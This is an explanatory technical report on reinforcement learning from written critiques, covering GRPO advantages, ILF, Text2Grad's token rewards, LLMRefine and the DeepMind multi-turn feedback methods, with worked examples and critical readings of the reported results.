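# Training language models to use written critiques, and whether the skill transfers to new critics

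## Scalar rewards, written critiques and what a model can do with them

In training with written critiques, a language model learns from comments on its answers, usually alongside a numerical score. Developers commonly finish training a language model with reinforcement learning, in which the model answers a prompt, a program or a second model scores the answer, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score is typically one number. A written critique gives more information because it points to the faulty step and often suggests a repair, as when a teacher corrects an essay or a programmer reviews a colleague's code. Such feedback is plentiful, since users complain about chatbot answers in words and compilers print error messages.

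Some of the methods aim to produce a model that answers better without comments on its work, while others aim for one that revises well when it receives them. The second aim raises the harder questions of whether a model that has learned to use comments from one source can use comments from another, and what it does with a comment that is wrong.

### Policy, reward and advantage

Reinforcement learning treats the language model as a *policy*, a rule that gives each possible output a probability. The expression $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The model writes the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, but a *scalar reward* $R(x,y)$ is a single number for the whole answer, often 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong.

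Training raises the expected reward by means of a policy-gradient update. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook chapter, reduces the update to one line, which for a language model reads

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is everything the model wrote before it. The gradient term is the direction to move the weights to make that token more likely. $A_t$ is the *advantage*, a measure of how much better the output did than some baseline. It sets the size and sign of the step, so a positive advantage makes the token more likely and a negative one makes it less likely.

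Algorithms differ mainly in where the baseline comes from. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), long the standard choice, trains a second network to estimate how much reward is still to come at each point in the answer. Reinforcement learning specialists call this network the value function or "the critic". In this report, as in other work on written feedback, a *critic* is instead whatever supplies written feedback on an answer, whether a person, another model, a tool or the policy itself. A *critique* is one piece of that feedback.

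*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced an algorithm that does without the value function, which is typically about as large as the policy and costly to train. Under Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) the policy answers the same prompt several times (64 times in that work), and the group's average reward serves as the baseline. For rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of answer $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

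and every token of the answer receives this same value. Suppose that one answer in a group of four is right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each token of the right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each token of the wrong ones about −0.58. A widely used variant, Dr. GRPO, leaves out the division by the standard deviation because, as *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains, it biases the gradient estimate. The two advantages are then +0.75 and −0.25.

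A group whose answers all earn the same reward produces no update, because every advantage in it is zero. If the policy solves a problem with probability $p$, this happens to a group of $G$ answers with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. For a problem that the policy solves once in a hundred attempts, 92% of groups of eight produce no update. The training recipe in *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) keeps only groups with at least one right and one wrong answer, which makes the comparison within each group meaningful but doesn't help with problems the policy never solves. The difficulty extends beyond GRPO. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that at a success rate of $\varepsilon$, a learner that sees only the reward needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ answers to estimate even one component of the gradient reliably.

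### One wrong answer, scored and criticised

For example, Song and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, for the largest possible sum of the cubes of 1,970 positive integers that add up to 2,007. The model correctly worked out that one integer should be 38 and the other 1,969 should each be 1, and that 38³ is 54,872. It then only had to add 1,969 to get 56,841, but it wrote 57,841, added 1,969 again to reach 59,810, and gave 59,110 as its final answer.

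This attempt gets a reward of 0, the same as a blank answer. If another answer in the group was right, GRPO would make every token of the attempt less likely, both the bad arithmetic and the sound argument about 38 and the ones. If no answer in the group was right, nothing would change.

The critic, a much larger model called Qwen3-235B, wrote that the approach was correct and the choice of integers optimal, that the only error was in the addition, and that the sum should be 56,841. It did not mention that the model had added 1,969 twice. On its second attempt the model answered 56,841, but it could have copied that number from the critique, so its success is limited evidence that it can use advice. Researchers who want to measure the use of advice have to rule out such copying. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) did so by masking the final answer wherever it appeared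 in full in a critique.

A critique can also lead a policy to answers it would seldom try. On a task of finding the shortest path through a grid, the same small model called a solvable grid "infeasible". The critic pointed out one legal move that the model had overlooked, and the model found the path when it revised its answer. Under ordinary GRPO, the model came to answer "infeasible" for every grid, presumably because that answer is right for grids with no path. The reward can only shift probability among answers that the policy already produces, so it could not correct the model once "infeasible" was the only answer it gave.

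Experiments can measure how much the wording of a critique adds beyond the fact that an answer failed. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, planted errors in good answers to hard questions about software, mathematics and logic, for instance by swapping cause and effect or deleting a crucial detail. They asked two models to improve the damaged answers, with varying amounts of help, and had a stronger model judge whether each planted error was gone.

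| Help given | Errors repaired by Gemini 3 Flash | Errors repaired by Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None, only a request to improve the answer | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| A statement that the answer is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| A statement of what the problem is | 92.8% | 65.85% |
| An explanation of how to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

The second row gives the model the same information as a reward of 0, but in words. For the smaller model, Qwen3-8B, this accounts for about 10 of the 32 points between no help and full help, and the content of the critique accounts for the rest. The last row somewhat overstates the value of critiques, because an explanation of the fix leaves the model little to work out. The first row shows that a strong model repairs most planted errors when merely asked for a better version, so a fair estimate of a critique's contribution has to subtract the gain from another attempt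 without one.

### The exchange and its two objectives

Song and colleagues formalize the exchange between policy and critic in a way that fits most methods in this field. Given a prompt $x_0$, the policy writes a *first attempt* $y_0$, which earns a reward $r_0 = R(x_0, y_0)$. The critic reads the prompt and the attempt and writes a critique $c_0$. A template combines the prompt, attempt and critique into a new prompt $x_1$, sometimes just by concatenating them. The policy reads $x_1$ and writes a *revision* $y_1$, which earns $r_1 = R(x_0, y_1)$. The cycle can continue for $H$ turns, or stop early once an answer is correct.

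The reward function always scores an answer against the original prompt, so a revision earns reward for solving the task, not for agreeing with the critic. The critic may have *privileged information*, meaning facts that the policy does not see, such as the correct solution or the results of hidden tests. The same exchange with the model's weights fixed is called inference-time refinement.

A designer can ask the policy to do well at either of two things. One is the expected reward of the first attempt alone:

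$$J_{\text{SingleTurn}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(x_0, y_0)\big]$$

The other is the expected sum of rewards over all the turns:

$$J_{\text{MultiTurn}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{h=0}^{H-1} r_h\Big]$$

First-attempt accuracy and the summed objective can rank policies differently. Suppose one policy gets 60% of first attempts and 70% of revisions right, and another gets 45% and 95%. With two turns and no early stopping, the first scores 1.30 on the summed objective and the second scores 1.40. Training on the sum would favour the second policy, even though it gives worse answers when used without a critic.

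A high sum also doesn't prove that the policy uses the critiques. Song and colleagues point out that the objective would still be well defined if meaningless tokens replaced every critique, and a policy could raise its score by learning to treat the second turn as a fresh try. They trained the same small Llama model with GRPO on each objective in turn and then tested its first attempts. On a logic puzzle about truth-tellers and liars, training on the first attempt alone gave 37.3% accuracy and training on both turns gave 35.2%. On the shortest-path task, the figures were 38.5% and 38.4%. They conclude that putting critiques into the conversation does little by itself to improve the first attempt, but their results include a large exception. On a puzzle about distances in a matrix of zeros and ones, first-attempt accuracy was 95.0% after training on both turns and 12.5% after training on the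 first attempt alone. Training on both turns can therefore improve first attempts on some tasks, but only a separate test of the first attempt shows whether it has.

### Three uses of a critique

Methods also differ in when they use the critique. Some use it only during training, for instance to produce a better revision for the policy to imitate or to assign rewards to particular words, and the finished model then answers without a critic. *More Than a Score* (2026), a paper on recommender systems, reviews several such methods, including recent ones that combine critiques and scalar rewards in a single run of reinforcement learning. The natural measure for a model trained this way is $J_{\text{SingleTurn}}$.

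In other methods, the model only reads the critique at inference. The weights don't change, and the benefit normally ends with the conversation. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, classifies Self-Refine and Reflexion as methods of this kind. In Self-Refine (2023), a model critiques its own answer, which is called a *self-critique*, and then revises it. Reflexion stores written reflections on failed attempts for the model to consult on later ones. The survey separates these methods from training methods by how long the effect lasts. A remark that step 3 contains an error redirects one answer if the model merely reads it, but can alter all later answers if it is used to update the weights.

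Still other methods train the policy on exchanges that contain critiques and also give it new critiques in use. Programming is the obvious setting, because test results and error messages are available both in training and in use, whereas comments from people mostly are not. Tayal and colleagues concede that several approaches do not fit a single branch of their scheme, and these methods are an example. Only these methods raise the question of the *unseen critic*, a critic whose feedback was absent from the policy's training, because the policy may apply habits learned from its training critics when it reads critiques from a new one.

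### Imitation learning from language feedback

Much of this work descends from a method published in 2022, when the usual way to train on human judgement was to ask people which of two outputs they preferred. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022) argued that each such comparison conveys little information and that a written comment conveys more. Their algorithm starts with a model's first attempt and a person's critique of it. The model reads the prompt, the attempt and the critique, then writes several revisions. A scoring function picks the revision that best incorporates the critique. Supervised training then makes the model more likely to produce that revision when given only the prompt.

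The last step no longer includes the critique or the first attempt, so the critique serves only as a training signal. In the update formula, the chosen revision has a weight of 1 and everything else has a weight of 0, so the policy learns to imitate good revisions but learns nothing from bad ones.

They tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts, using 100 critiques they wrote themselves. The policy was GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest model. Human judges preferred the trained model's summaries to human-written ones 51% of the time, compared with 44% for a model trained on unrevised first attempts. Each figure has a standard error of 5 points, so the gap is weak evidence that the critiques helped the finished model. The evidence that they helped the revisions is much stronger. When the model was given the critique and the scoring function chose among its revisions, 72% of the chosen revisions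 incorporated at least one of the critic's points, compared with 15% of revisions written without a critique.

Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, named the method imitation learning from language feedback (ILF), made it iterative and raised the number of critiques to 5,000. The second step had originally selected the revision closest in meaning to the critique, but on this larger set, with critiques from many different annotators, that did no better than a random choice. The researchers instead asked a language model whether each revision incorporated the feedback, and the revision it favoured beat a random one 56% of the time. Picking the longest revision would have done better, at 65%, though that rule presumably works for little besides summaries. The summaries improved steadily as the number of critiques grew, and ILF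 matched or beat training on human-written summaries at every amount of data.

All of this depends on the first step, in which the model acts on the critique. Scheurer and colleagues tested this step alone with a simple task. The model received a sentence containing up to ten offensive words and feedback naming up to three of them to remove, and its output counted as correct only if it matched the target exactly. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, succeeded 38.5% of the time. The next largest, with 6.7 billion, succeeded 8.2% of the time, and the two smallest scored below 2%. A version of the largest model with extra training to follow instructions did no better, scoring 35.8%. The researchers concluded that only the largest models used feedback more than a negligible amount of the time, and they used only those models in the rest of their experiments. Later models use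 feedback far better, but still incompletely. Jiang and colleagues found that Claude 3.7, a leading model of early 2025, failed to correct some of its errors even after as many as ten rounds of critiques from a critic that could see the right answers.

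## Turning a critique into rewards for particular words

Imitation learning from language feedback trains a policy on good revisions and discards the faulty first attempts. Other methods train on the faulty attempts and use the critique to decide which words should become less likely. They do this by giving each token its own advantage $A_t$ in the update formula. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that when a single good step in the middle makes an answer succeed, the update reinforces irrelevant preamble just as strongly as that step.

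### Fine-grained human feedback

The approach grew out of work with human annotators. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023), Wu, Hu and colleagues had a small model answer ambiguous factual questions from supplied passages, then asked people to mark the *spans*, or runs of consecutive words, that contained errors. Annotators sorted the spans into two categories, one for irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text and one for false or unverifiable text. They recorded missing information for the answer as a whole, because an omission has no words to mark.

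Annotators reading the same answer seldom agreed on exactly where an error began and ended. They agreed much more often on whether a clause was irrelevant or a sentence was false, so the researchers trained one classifier to judge clauses and another to judge sentences. Each classifier gave a reward of +1 or −1 at the last token of each clause or sentence it judged. A third model scored completeness once, at the end of the answer, and PPO trained the policy on a weighted sum of the three rewards.

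Judges rated the resulting answers better than those from ordinary preference training in 30.5% of cases and worse in 24.5%, with ties in the rest. A separate experiment on toxic text gives cleaner evidence that reward placement matters, because both versions used the same toxicity detector. The trained model's toxicity was 0.130 when the detector scored only the finished text, and 0.081 when it scored the text after every sentence and the reward was the change in toxicity.

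Someone has to define fixed categories for each task and choose their weights, and the rewards can conflict. When Wu and colleagues removed the relevance classifier, answers became 76% longer because the policy copied large parts of the passages.

### From a critique to token rewards

*Text2Grad* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the fixed categories with free-form critiques. First, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, reads a prompt and an answer, reasons about the answer's quality, writes a one-paragraph critique, and quotes the phrases that most help or harm the answer. The instructions require each quoted phrase to be based on a point in the critique, and they allow at most two good and two poor phrases per summary. For code, GPT-4o also receives privileged information in the form of test results and error messages.

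GPT-4o takes no part in the reinforcement learning that follows. A smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, learns from the annotations to write a critique and a list of spans as one continuous text. Wang and colleagues call this a reward model, although it outputs no score. During training the policy answers a prompt and the reward model criticises the answer. A program then looks up each quoted phrase in the answer and gives every token a reward:

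$$\delta_t = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if token } t \text{ is in a good span} \\ -1 & \text{if token } t \text{ is in a poor span} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The text of the critique plays no further part. PPO adds a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, which gives a total reward $r_t$ for each token, and then computes the advantages:

$$A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l \,\big[\, r_{t+l} + \gamma V_{t+l+1} - V_{t+l} \,\big]$$

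Here $V_t$ is the value function's estimate just before token $t$. The discount factor $\gamma$ and the setting $\lambda$ both lie between 0 and 1, and their product determines how quickly a reward's influence fades over the tokens before it. PPO multiplies each advantage by the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one, and limits that ratio's effect so that one batch of answers can't move the policy far.

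In Text2Grad, the policy sees only the original prompt. It never reads a critique or writes a revision, so the method trains it to write better first attempts, not to revise them.

### A six-word example

Suppose the policy writes "Curie won three Nobels including chemistry", with one token per word. She won two, so the reward model marks "three Nobels" as poor and "chemistry" as good. Let the decay $\gamma\lambda$ be 0.95, and set the value estimates and the drift penalty to zero. We can then compute the advantages backwards from the last word, whose advantage is its own reward. Every earlier word's advantage is its own reward plus 0.95 times the next word's advantage. The last column of the table shows what happens if the same total reward, −1, arrives all at the end.

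| Word | Token reward | Advantage from token rewards | Advantage from a single end reward of −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curie | 0 | −0.99 | −0.77 |
| won | 0 | −1.04 | −0.81 |
| three | −1 | −1.09 | −0.86 |
| Nobels | −1 | −0.10 | −0.90 |
| including | 0 | 0.95 | −0.95 |
| chemistry | +1 | 1.00 | −1.00 |

The single end reward penalises "chemistry" most, although it is the only word that deserves praise. Token rewards correct this, but they locate the error only roughly. "Curie" and "won" get almost the same penalty as "three" because the algorithm treats each word as partly responsible for whatever follows it. "Nobels" gets almost no penalty because a good word follows soon after.

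A faster decay localises the penalty better. With a decay factor of 0.5, the six advantages are −0.34, −0.69, −1.38, −0.75, 0.50 and 1.00. A trained value function would also reduce the penalty on early words if it predicted that an error would follow, since the advantage measures only the difference from that prediction.

Wang and colleagues define a "natural language gradient" in which each token's weight in the update is its own reward $\delta_t$. Under that definition, "Curie" and "won" would get no penalty, but PPO weights each token by the advantage $A_t$ instead. Wang and colleagues also say that in a coding case, a single update "rewrites only the highlighted lines". This is an overstatement, because penalties also reach earlier tokens and the update changes model weights that every answer depends on.

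### The claim of "nearly 3×" better credit assignment

Wang and colleagues calculate that token rewards are "nearly 3×" more effective at assigning credit early in an answer. Suppose an error occurs 20 tokens before the end, and a reward is multiplied by 0.95 for each token it is carried back. For the tokens before the error, a reward placed at the error is $0.95^{-20} \approx 2.8$ times as strong as one placed at the end, because it is carried back 20 fewer tokens.

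This ratio depends only on the decay and the distance, so it would be the same for a perfect critique and a useless one. It is 1.2 with a decay of 0.99, and 169 with a decay of 0.95 and an error 100 tokens from the end. With no decay it is 1, which is the relevant case for a comparison with GRPO, where a reward at the end reaches every token at full strength. The calculation also holds the value function constant, although a trained value function helps carry information about a final reward back to earlier tokens.

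Token rewards have a benefit even without decay. In the example, a decay of 1 gives the six words advantages of −1, −1, −1, 0, 1 and 1, whereas an end reward gives all six −1. Token rewards therefore keep an error from lowering the advantages of good material after it. They do much less for good material before it, unless the critic marks that material as good.

### Results on summaries, code and general questions

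Wang and colleagues compared Text2Grad with PPO using an ordinary scalar reward. The summaries come from Scheurer and colleagues' larger set of Reddit posts. ROUGE-L measures how closely the word sequence of a summary matches that of a human-written one. The code figure is the average share of problems solved on the first try across four sets of short Python problems. AlpacaEval gives the percentage of general instructions on which an automatic judge prefers the model's answer to a reference model's.

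| Training | Summaries (ROUGE-L) | Code (% solved) | General instructions (AlpacaEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 0.195 | 61.1 | 22.6 |
| PPO with a scalar reward | 0.262 | 62.5 | 32.4 |
| Text2Grad, annotated without reasoning | 0.275 | 59.2 | 28.6 |
| Text2Grad | 0.291 | 66.1 | 34.7 |

Text2Grad beats PPO on all three tasks by modest amounts, but some of the gaps are larger in the paper's prose than in its tables. On summaries, the lead over PPO is 6.7 ROUGE-L points in the prose but 2.9 in the table, where 6.7 is the lead over direct preference optimization. On HumanEval+, one of the four code sets, the lead is 3.6 points in the prose but 0.6 in the table, a difference of one problem out of 164. The tables have no error bars. With a second policy, Mistral-7B, the lead over PPO was 1.0 ROUGE-L point on summaries and 2.9 points on code.

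For the third row, GPT-4o marked the spans without first reasoning about the answer and explaining its judgement. On code, the policy then did worse than the untrained model, so badly placed token rewards can be worse than no training. Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*, offer a likely reason, which is that a model has to search for an error and does so by writing. They showed models the correct solution to a problem together with their own wrong answer, and this alone had little effect on the probabilities that the models gave to their words around the error. When the same models wrote critiques with the same solution in view, they found errors that their probabilities had not revealed. Even then, the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, quoted a sentence close to a real error in only about 20% of wrong answers, while the much stronger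 GPT-5.2 did so in 57% to 67%.

Marking more words did not help. When Wang and colleagues labelled individual tokens, about 70% of them received a reward, including many verbs and function words. ROUGE-L was then 0.196, practically the same as with no reinforcement learning. Spans marked by people covered far less text and gave 0.286, nearly as good as spans marked by GPT-4o. The method's lead over PPO also depends on how rewards are weighted within a span. Full rewards for nouns and verbs and a fifth of that for other words gave 0.237, and rewards that faded from the start of each span to its end gave 0.253, both below PPO.

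The trained reward model reproduces GPT-4o's marks only roughly. It recovered 71% of the tokens that GPT-4o had marked as poor in code, 43% in summaries and 22% in answers to general instructions. Wang and colleagues argue that precision matters more than recall, because missing a token only weakens the update, whereas giving it the wrong sign corrupts the update. But precision was also low on general instructions, where GPT-4o had marked as poor only 46% of the tokens that the reward model penalised. Text2Grad still beat PPO on that task, so the training evidently tolerates a lot of noise.

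Three people checked 100 annotations per task and agreed with 82% to 94% of them. Some of the mismatches may therefore be reasonable alternatives, though checking the marks a model made gives little information about the errors it missed.

Each training step took only 9% to 11% longer than with PPO, and GPT-4o's annotations cost about $73 in total.

### What the numbers keep and what they lose

Song and colleagues object that converting critiques into span rewards "ultimately collapses the text into the same order of numerical signals as regular RL". Tayal and colleagues similarly order training methods by how much they compress feedback, from keeping the whole critique to reducing it to one number.

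A defender of Text2Grad can reply that its numerical rewards preserve the location of an error. In the sum-of-cubes problem, Text2Grad could assign +1 to the span containing the sound argument about 38 and the ones, and −1 to the span containing the false sum.

Rewards for particular words leave out the critique's information about how to fix the error. A penalty only moves probability to alternatives that were already reasonably likely under the policy. In Wang and colleagues' coding example, the task was to decide whether two strings of brackets could balance when joined in either order. According to the critique, the program failed to check the two joined strings. The policy received a penalty on a faulty loop and positive rewards for the rest of the program, but neither specified the missing checks, so the policy had to find them by itself.

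Omissions are harder still, because no span in the summary corresponds to the missing content. In another of their examples, a summary of a new novelist's post leaves out the writer's worry that the manuscript may be rejected. The annotation marks "first time author" and "finding a good editor" as poor, presumably because they take up space that should have gone to the worry. Penalising those phrases does not teach the policy to mention rejection.

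Maniparambil and colleagues used a different method to measure how much locating an error and explaining it each contribute. The model recomputes the probability of each token in its own wrong answer with the critique in context, and the change in probability is that token's training signal. Each item in the critique quotes part of the answer and explains why it is wrong. The researchers compared the change just after an error with the changes after sound sentences in the same answer, expressing the difference in standard deviations.

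On logic puzzles, the full critique lowered the probability of the model's mistaken continuation by 0.62, compared with 0.47 for the reason alone and 0.16 for the quotation alone. For a larger model, the quotation alone raised the probability of the mistake. The quotation did the most to concentrate the changes around the error, while the reason did the most to push them in the right direction.

Text2Grad doesn't share that last problem, because the program sets the sign of the reward itself. But a −1 only makes a word less likely, without indicating which words should become more likely. In the experiment, the critique also shifted probability toward useful alternatives. With the critique in view, the model's preferred next word became a marker of self-correction, such as "Wait" or "But", at 24% of the positions examined after an error, compared with 8% after sound sentences.

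Evidence from training supports the same conclusion. In *Beyond Corrected Actions*, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained agents, which are models that carry out a task in many steps, such as changing a flight booking or shopping online. An expert model found the wrong steps in a student model's attempts, critiqued each one and supplied the correct action. One version of the training taught the student to produce the critique, and another taught it to produce the correct action. Both versions used the same wrong steps, so they differed only in what the student learned to produce. The critique version did better in all eight combinations of student and task, by 5.0 percentage points on average. The largest difference was on the shopping task, where one small student succeeded 54.8% of the time after learning critiques and 37.1% after learning corrections.

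Knowing which parts of an answer to reward is still useful. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), a model also rereads its answers alongside feedback, and an ablation averages the token advantages into a single number for each answer. This version still beat GRPO, which shows that feedback can improve even a scalar signal, but the version that kept a separate signal at each position did considerably better. Song and colleagues are therefore right that span rewards discard useful content, but wrong if they mean that span rewards offer nothing beyond an ordinary reward.

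### Located errors as text

A critique can keep both its location and its wording if a model simply reads it. Xu, Deutsch and colleagues (2023), in *LLMRefine*, used the error spans that Wu and colleagues had collected, along with marked translations and summaries, to train a model that lists each error's location, type and severity in words. PaLM 2, a Google language model whose weights stayed fixed, then read the list and rewrote the answer. The process can repeat for up to ten rounds. A new version with score $s_{\text{new}}$ replaces the old one with probability

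$$p = \min\!\left(1,\; e^{(s_{\text{new}} - s_{\text{old}})/(nT)}\right)$$

where $n$ is a constant and the temperature $T$ falls each round. Better versions always replace worse ones. A worse version can also replace a better one, mostly in the early rounds, which lets the search escape from an answer that no small edit would improve.

On question answering, a single round raised ROUGE-L from 17.6 to 26.1. A bare request to improve the answer raised it to 19.2, and a request that included a numerical quality score raised it to 21.9, so about half of the total gain came from the description of the errors. On translation, the gains were at most one point on MetricX, an automatic quality score. On one English-to-German test, however, a bare request to improve lowered quality from 83.1 to 78.9, while feedback that located the errors raised it to 83.5.

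These results came from error marks that were no more accurate than Text2Grad's. On the translation tests, 28% to 30% of the characters the model marked were in real errors, and it marked 21% to 31% of all the characters in real errors. Error marks from professional annotators improved the revised translations by only 0.2 to 0.3 points more than the model's marks did. A model that reads a mistaken mark may be able to ignore it, whereas a gradient update applies every −1.

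LLMRefine needs its error-finding model for every new answer because it leaves the policy unchanged. Text2Grad trains the policy but never shows it a critique. A combined method would show criticism of particular words to the policy and reward it for revising well. Several methods from 2026 come close, but each lacks part of this combination.

Zeng and colleagues keep the wrong step visible during training and add a message that it was wrong. The student then learns to write the critique and the correction itself, rather than to read someone else's critique. The critique applies to a whole step, not to particular words.

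Maniparambil and colleagues have a model continue an answer after reading criticism of specific passages, but only at inference. During training, the model reads the criticism only to rescore an answer it has already written. In the inference test, they cut a wrong answer at the first sentence quoted in the critique, inserted the critique and let the model continue. On 19 mathematics problems that the model had failed to solve in eight tries, 9.3% of the continuations were correct, compared with 4.3% in a control that cut the answer at a fixed point and added only a sentence saying that the reasoning needed correcting. Because the control changed both the cutting point and the critique, the comparison can't separate the effect of locating the error from that of explaining it. In addition, the critic had seen the correct solution.

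*MulFeRL* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy on answers it writes after reading a critique, and gives credit only when an automatic check confirms progress. However, the critique summarises what went wrong across a group of failed answers and is not tied to particular words in any of them.

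## Rewarding a model for revising after it reads a critique

The most direct way to teach a model to use critiques is to put them in its prompt during training and reward it when a later answer is right. Two papers that Google DeepMind released in February 2026 do this. Klissarov, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, call their method reinforcement learning with language feedback (RL2F). Cook, Antognini and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning*, name theirs after the psychological term for how children learn to learn from other people. The two methods are nearly identical, and the second paper's five authors all worked on the first, so the papers are not independent confirmation of each other.

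### How a training conversation works

Training uses ordinary problems with checkable answers, such as competition mathematics. The policy (the "student" in both papers) and the critic (the "teacher") take turns as in the exchange that Song and colleagues formalized. An automatic checker tests each answer, and the conversation ends when the policy gives a correct one.

The critic sees privileged information, either the reference solution or the results of running the policy's code on tests. It is told to guide the policy without revealing the answer, and Klissarov and colleagues found that it revealed the answer in less than 1% of cases. Because the critic has the solution, it doesn't need to be better at math than the policy, so a frozen copy of the policy can serve as the critic. Cook and colleagues found that training with a stronger critic made little difference to the resulting policy.

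Both papers describe the conversation as a partially observable Markov decision process, which is a decision problem in which the learner sees only part of the situation. In the notation used so far, one turn is

$$s_t = (o_t, k_t), \qquad y_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid o_t), \qquad c_t \sim \mathcal{M}(\cdot \mid o_t, y_t, k_t), \qquad o_{t+1} = (o_t, y_t, c_t)$$

The state $s_t$ consists of the observation $o_t$, which is the conversation so far, starting with the problem, and the critic's hidden knowledge $k_t$. This knowledge can be a reference solution, which stays the same throughout, or test results, which change with each attempt. The policy writes its answer $y_t$ from $o_t$ alone. The critic $\mathcal{M}$ then writes its critique $c_t$ using $o_t$, $y_t$ and $k_t$. The policy can learn about $k_t$ only from what the critic writes.

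The model receives one reward at the end of the conversation. Klissarov and colleagues describe a flat reward of 1 for reaching a correct answer within the turn limit, which gives the model no incentive to answer correctly sooner. Cook and colleagues discount the reward by a factor of 0.7 per turn. If the discount is applied in the usual way, a first correct answer at turn $t$ earns $0.7^t$, with $t = 0$ for the first attempt, so success on the fourth and last turn earns 0.34. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, tested a steeper discount that halves the reward with each turn, and found that it cut the number of attempts by about 10% without lowering the success rate.

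Cook and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model, on 2,000 olympiad-level math problems from Omni-MATH. They used GRPO, sampling eight conversations of up to four turns for each problem, and left out the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model.

GRPO compares the eight conversations with one another, as it would eight single answers. Suppose two of them reach the right answer on the first attempt, one on the second turn, two on the fourth, and three never do.

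| First correct answer | Conversations | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 2 | 1 | +1.44 |
| Second turn | 1 | 0.70 | +0.69 |
| Fourth turn | 2 | 0.34 | −0.20 |
| Never | 3 | 0 | −1.05 |

The two conversations that succeeded on the fourth turn get a negative advantage. The policy eventually repaired its answer in them, but the discount for taking four turns put their reward below the group's average, so the update makes those conversations slightly less likely. On a harder problem, where one conversation succeeds on the fourth turn and seven fail, the successful one gets an advantage of +2.65. A correct first attempt in its place would get the same advantage, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the discount. Success after several critiques therefore gets the largest advantage on problems that the policy rarely solves any other way.

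Those are also the problems where ordinary GRPO learns least. If the policy solves a problem in 1% of attempts, and critiques raise its chance of success within four turns to 20%, the share of groups without a success would fall from 92% to 17%.

The drawback is a coarse training signal. Every word the policy writes in a conversation shares one advantage, including the words of the wrong first attempt. When a conversation ends well, the update reinforces the original mistake along with the repair. The same mistake will also appear in failed conversations, which should offset much of this effect over many groups, but the method lacks word-level rewards like those in Text2Grad that could separate the mistake from the repair.

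### Learning to learn

Both papers call this meta-learning, or learning to learn, because the policy adapts in two ways. Within a conversation, the weights stay fixed and the policy adapts only through the text in its prompt. Its fourth answer can differ from its first because the prompt now contains three failed attempts and three critiques. Between conversations, GRPO updates the weights, which reinforces the habits of reading and revising that led to correct answers. Cook and colleagues call the first process the inner loop and the second the outer loop.

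Many earlier meta-learning methods also change the weights in the inner loop, so the outer loop has to differentiate through those changes. Klissarov and colleagues avoid this extra computation because language models can already adapt to some extent by reading. They compare their method to RL², the 2016 meta-learning method that RL2F is named after. In RL², reinforcement learning trains a network to adapt to each new task without changing its weights, by taking in its own past rewards. In RL2F, a critique appears only after a failure, so it conveys the same information as a reward of 0, plus an explanation.

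When the conversation ends, the model still loses what it learned from reading the critique. Klissarov and colleagues describe turning such temporary gains into lasting knowledge as an unsolved problem.

To look for the inner loop directly, Cook and colleagues measured the model's loss on the correct answer after each comment from the critic. This loss falls as the model gives the correct answer a higher probability. The loss showed no clear trend over the conversation for untrained Gemma, but it fell for a version trained on successful ten-turn conversations. This is good evidence that the trained model gets closer to the answer by reading the conversation, but it doesn't show how much the critic's comments contribute. A growing list of failed attempts can raise the probability of the right answer by elimination, even if the model ignores the comments.

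### Why the reward does not require the critique

Song and colleagues' point about replacing critiques with uninformative tokens also applies to the reward, because a policy can raise its score just by making better use of the extra attempts.

Extra attempts alone can greatly increase the number of problems a model solves. A policy that has a 20% chance of solving a problem on each independent try will solve it within four tries 59% of the time and within ten tries 89% of the time. A graph of problems solved against turns would climb steeply for this policy even though it used no critiques.

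Liu and colleagues in effect ran the experiment with uninformative tokens. They trained five small models on mathematics over five turns and replaced the critique with a stock message such as "try again", which reveals only that the last answer was wrong. Within five attempts, these models solved 5.5 to 10.9 percentage points more problems than models trained on single answers. Qwen2.5-3B, for example, solved 88.5% instead of 79.7%. The wording of the message made little difference.

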